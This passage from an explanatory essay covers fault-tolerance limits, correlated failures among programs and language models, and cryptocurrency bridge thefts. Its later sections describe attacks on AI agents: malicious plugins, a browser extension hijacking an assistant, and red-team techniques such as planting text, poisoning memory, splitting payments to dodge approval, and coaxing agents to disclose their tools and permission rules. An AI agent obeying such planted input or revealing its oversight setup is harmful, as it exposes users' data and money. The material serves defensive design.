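or about once in 270 years. If the 5% is instead the chance that an attacker finds a flaw in software that all seven run, the attacker gets all of them at once, and the limit fails about once in 20 years.

Most real systems probably fall in between. In the middle row of the table, an attacker has a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw that compromises every agent, and separate causes bring each agent's total yearly chance of being compromised to 5%.

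| Yearly chance of exceeding the fault limit | 7 agents (limit 2) | 13 agents (limit 4) |
|---|---|---|
| All causes separate | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| A fifth of the risk shared | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| All of the risk shared | 5% | 5% |

Nearly doubling the number of agents cuts the risk to about a thirteenth of its original level when the causes are separate, but barely reduces it when even a fifth of the risk is shared.

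### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers hoped to avoid shared flaws by having separate teams write versions of the same program and choosing the output by vote, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether such programs fail independently in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases.

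Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Many of the shared faults came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Programs from one university shared faults with programs from the other, and the programmer with the most experience of this kind of system made several of the same mistakes as others.

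Voting would still have cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. The average program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and the published counts imply that at least two programs in a randomly chosen group of three would fail together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that figure would have been about one. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may work but is less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, and they advised against using it where lives are at stake until more evidence was available.

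Those figures are for random inputs, but an attacker who found one of the two cases that made eight programs fail could submit it every time.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. Language models have made the extra versions cheap, and people have started to experiment with N-version programming again, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A company could likewise run its agents on models from different developers and hope that they fail independently.

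Different language models often make the same ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer. It was also greater between more accurate models, even from different developers, which suggests that the problem may not go away as models improve.

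The overlap was even larger on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting could not identify which one.

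Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the overlap as a number of independent votes. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k−1)φ)

independent voters. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula gives 2.2 votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never be wrong together. The sentences included many on which people disagree too, so the overlap might be smaller on clearer questions.

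A fault limit concerns several agents failing at once, and measuring how often pairs fail together can underestimate how often larger groups do. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a joint failure. Still, the result is consistent with the radar programs, in which more versions failed together than expected.

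Language models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters.

### Choosing a different model or a better one

The obvious remedy is to pick models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this does less than one might hope. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

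p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Suppose two models are each fooled 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be fooled 4% of the time. Using one of their methods, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families, which would raise the figure to 9.8% and 8.2% respectively. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower the 9.8% to 4.2%, so in this example halving the error rates helps more than choosing models from different families.

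In tests using two methods of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, pairs of models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as pairs from the same family. The rates were 8.9% for different families and 9.8% for the same family with the first method, and 8.9% and 8.4% with the second.

Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An operator asks two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses cases where both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors in tests on written answers.

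All of these studies measure honest mistakes, but a designer facing an attacker needs to know how often one attack works on several models. Two models might misread the same law but react differently to a planted instruction. There is some evidence that attacks carry over, since Ju and colleagues' insider, trained against one model, also disrupted groups running on six others. Even so, a designer can't simply put a correlation of 0.39 into the fault-limit calculation.

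### How many implementations a fault limit needs

A flaw in one piece of software stays within the fault limit only if no more than f agents run that software. A group of 3f+1 agents therefore needs at least four different implementations. With seven agents (f = 2), three of the implementations could run on two agents each and the fourth on one.

Suppose each implementation has a 5% yearly chance of an exploitable flaw, independently of the others. Flaws in any two would compromise at least three agents, and the chance of that is 1.4%. This is much lower than the 5% for seven identical agents, but almost four times the figure for seven agents with separate risks. If the implementations share misunderstandings, as the students' programs did, the true risk is higher.

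Diversity also creates a new way for honest agents to disagree. If two programs handle a rare input differently, the group may split even though no agent is compromised. The operator then has to find out which version is right, possibly while the whole system is stopped.

### One outage and three thefts

The table compares the fault limits of four systems with what went wrong in each. The first case is an outage with no attacker. The other three are cryptocurrency thefts, where the rules for moving money are public enough to check against what happened.

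| System | Limit on paper | What failed | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2020 | One crashed server in three | One network switch, partly | Six and a half hours of disruption | Full service, no data loss reported |
| Ronin, March 2022 | Four stolen keys in nine | One company's systems, which could reach five keys | 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a dollar-backed coin | The company promised to repay users |
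| Liquid, September 2026 | Ten compromised signers in fifteen | One bug in the shared software | About 4,000 bitcoin ($320 million) | 3,400 bitcoin |
| Chainflip | 99 stolen key shares in 150 | Not published | $12 million | None reported |

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, kept important settings on a small cluster of servers. The servers used Raft, an agreement protocol for servers that may crash but never send false information. Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, describe how a partly working switch cut the link between server 1 and the leader, server 3. Both could still reach server 2.

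Server 1 treated the leader as failed and kept calling elections in which it voted for itself. Server 2 could still reach server 3 and voted for it. The cluster couldn't accept changes while the elections were unresolved, which the proofs call a loss of liveness. This happened even though no server had crashed and two of the three could communicate throughout.

The switch recovered after six minutes. By then, an automatic system that relied on the cluster had replaced two healthy main databases. Because of a separate defect, Cloudflare then had to rebuild every copy of both databases. One of them handled logins and was too large to rebuild quickly, so rebuilding it took up most of the six and a half hours. At the worst point, only 75% of requests to Cloudflare's API succeeded.

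Despite their title, Lianza and Snook accept in a postscript that "omission fault" is a better name for what happened. Messages went missing, but no machine sent false ones, and a protocol can survive missing messages without Byzantine fault tolerance. They also defend choosing a simpler protocol, because a complex one is harder to build correctly and debug. The outage partly supports their argument, since much of the damage came from a defect in the recovery software that a stronger agreement protocol would not have fixed.

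### Nine keys and one break-in

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for the game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held their deposits on another blockchain. Releasing a deposit required signatures from five of nine validators, so a thief with only four validators' keys could not release any deposits.

Sky Mavis ran four of Ronin's nine validators itself. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), another organisation, the Axie DAO, ran a fifth. In November 2021, the DAO allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody removed the permission. In March 2022, an attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and could then obtain all five signatures.

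At most six organisations held Ronin's nine keys, and a single break-in gave the attacker enough signatures to steal from the bridge. Even if Sky Mavis had removed the permission that gave it a fifth signature, an attacker with its own four keys would have needed only one more.

Sky Mavis had required only five signatures because some validators kept falling behind. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight, so five keys were no longer enough to take the money. But all withdrawals would now stop if any two validators were offline, and an attacker with Sky Mavis's four keys could still freeze the bridge.

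Ronin's operators called the small number of validators the root cause and promised to add more. Adding validators would help only if separate organisations ran the new ones and kept their keys apart, because an attacker who compromises one company's systems gains every key those systems can use, however many there are.

The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and couldn't. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals. Sky Mavis repaid users with money from a $150 million funding round, its own reserves and the core team's personal funds. The signature rule did nothing to protect users, who depended on the company's ability to raise money.

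### Fifteen honest signers

Liquid had a stricter rule and better-separated keys. People use this network, developed by Blockstream, to trade tokens that each stand for one bitcoin. Fifteen known companies run its signers, each with a key in special hardware, and releasing real bitcoin takes eleven signatures.

On 6 September 2026, somebody used a bug in the Liquid Network's software to create about 4,000 tokens with no bitcoin behind them, and then redeemed them. *Liquid Network* (Sawinyh, 2026) explains that the signers' hardware correctly confirmed that the payment was going to an approved address and that the right number of tokens had been destroyed. Nobody had stolen a key, and every signer that approved the payment was following the protocol, so no agent met the definition of a compromised agent.

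Narula (2026) remarks that 10,000 signers would not have done meaningfully better. The bug was in code that recorded which cryptographic proofs a machine had already checked. A formal proof that the cryptography was correct would not have revealed it, because the guarantee also depended on all the software around the cryptography.

The system had some diversity, but the machines that differed didn't control the money. Apparently some machines ran older versions without the bug, and the network split over the block of transactions that contained the false tokens. The website mempool.space, which runs its own copy of the software, never accepted that block, but it had no vote and couldn't stop the signers from paying.

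If five of the fifteen signers had run a version that rejected the false tokens, only ten would have been left to approve the block, one short of the quorum. The network would have halted until somebody worked out which version was right, which is much less harmful than losing nearly all its bitcoin.

A limit on withdrawals would have helped even if nobody had found the bug. If the signers had refused to release more than 5% of the reserve in a day, or about 210 of some 4,200 bitcoin, the thief could have taken only that much before the first public warning, which came almost four hours after the payment. But a theft that small might have attracted less attention and gone on for longer. The limit would also delay honest users, since somebody redeeming 1,000 bitcoin would have to wait five days.

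Sawinyh also suggests pausing withdrawals when they exceed some fraction of the reserve, but thinks this would have saved nothing because a single payment did the damage. A pause triggered after the reserve had fallen would have come too late, but a size check before signing would have blocked the payment. SideSwap, the service that redeemed the tokens for the attacker, later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals.

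The attackers called themselves white hats, hackers who expose flaws so that they get fixed. They returned 3,400 bitcoin and kept 598.5, worth about $47 million, according to Gizmodo. By 18 September, Liquid had resumed some transactions, but users still couldn't withdraw their bitcoin.

Less is known about the theft from Chainflip, a service for exchanging one cryptocurrency for another. Chainflip used threshold signatures, with the key split among 150 validators so that any 100 could sign, and the validators replaced the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that a thief still produced a valid signature and took $12 million. It seems unlikely that anybody broke into 100 separate machines within three days. A shared weakness in how the validators made or stored the key seems more likely, but Chainflip has said only that it found the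 cause and fixed it.

### Language-model agents under attack

Real attackers have already tried to reach language-model agents through their add-ons. OpenClaw, an open-source system for running agents, appeared in January 2026 and had more than 2,100 agents within two days. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* reports 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace, including some that posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Within the first week, over 1,800 installations were exposing passwords and access keys.

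These plugins were a real attack, but Microsoft doesn't say how many people installed them or what the victims lost. The exposed keys are weaker evidence because they show only what a thief could have taken. Counts of software flaws are also weaker evidence, since a flaw that someone reports and fixes in time may never harm anybody. A security audit found 512 flaws in OpenClaw, and in 2025 researchers and companies published 99 for software related to the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting models to tools.

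The way plugins spread is more worrying for a fault limit than their number. If all four purchasing agents use the same plugin to convert currencies, one malicious update compromises all four, along with the agents of every other company that uses the plugin. Running the agents on models from four developers wouldn't prevent this. Removing the payments agent's ability to install plugins would at least protect the agent with the most dangerous powers.

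Other cases are demonstrations by researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams published attacks on AI agents within about ten days in July 2026. One of them, the security firm Manifold Security, showed that any other extension installed in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant accepted the extension's requests as if they came from the user. A user who had allowed the assistant to act without asking would see nothing. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not that a criminal ever used it.

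Microsoft Research's attacks on its internal platform were also demonstrations, although the agents there worked for real people. A successful demonstration shows that an attacker can do at least that much, but not how often attackers do it or whether the owner would have noticed in time to limit the loss.

### What a year of testing deployed agents found

In June 2026, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published lessons from twelve months of tests on agents in service. The most consistent weakness was the step where a person approves an action. Testers wore people down with repeated requests or kept the agent from asking for approval. They also split a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review.

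A rule that limits single actions needs another that limits totals, as the purchasing team's payment rules show. Payments above $500 need a second agent's signature, but an attacker who wants $9,600 could avoid that rule by requesting twenty payments of $480. The separate limit of $1,000 a day on small payments would let only two through each day, so fourteen of them, totaling $6,720, would go through before the weekly review.

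Microsoft recommends several changes to how agents request approval. Fixed software, rather than the model, should decide when to ask. The request should break a combined action into its parts and describe what the tools will actually do, because a hijacked agent can describe a harmful payment in harmless terms. Irreversible actions should need stronger approval than reversible ones.

The testers got into systems most reliably by planting text from outside. They often combined this with an attack on the agent's memory, where one success could affect later sessions. PBFT's scheduled cleaning would not remove the planted text, because a restored machine keeps its records. Wiping the agent's memory would remove the text, but also everything useful the agent had learned.

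Testers also planted misleading information early in a session and relied on it later. No single message looked suspicious, so catching the attack required monitoring the whole session, which most of the systems did not do. The most damaging attacks often began with testers asking the agent which tools it had and when it needed permission, and the agent frequently told them.

The updated list of weaknesses includes trust between agents. A compromised agent can claim a false identity or greater permissions, and an agent that assigns work may believe it. Microsoft wants every agent to prove its identity with cryptography and no agent to gain permissions merely by stating its role. Like signed messages, the identity check would stop an impostor but not a hijacked agent, which still has its genuine key.

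The lessons don't include success rates or the number of systems tested, so "very high frequency" could describe most of ten systems or most of a thousand. Testers also have time, permission and a reason to keep trying until something works, so their results are better evidence of which defences fail first than of how many agents criminals have hijacked.

### What never reaches the record

All three thefts are on the list because they got past the signature rule. If the attacker had taken Sky Mavis's four keys but failed to find the forgotten permission, the rule would have prevented the theft. The company might then have discovered the break-in and replaced the keys without telling the public. Nobody outside the companies concerned can tell how common such cases are. Some companies may not know about their own, because a compromised machine can behave correctly while its attacker waits to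 compromise more.

The number of systems at risk is also missing. Three thefts would be alarming among thirty similar systems, but among thirty thousand they would suggest that the method works well. Even a single system's risk is hard to estimate from its history. Liquid had run since 2018 before its theft, and one such loss in eight years is consistent with a yearly risk from about 0.3% to 53%.

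Cryptocurrency thefts are also unusually visible. Anyone can watch the money leave on a public blockchain, and outsiders raised the alarm about Liquid before the companies that ran it did. A hijacked purchasing agent that pays one supplier 3% too much would leave no such trace. The company would have only ordinary, properly approved invoices, and might never discover the overpayment or report it.
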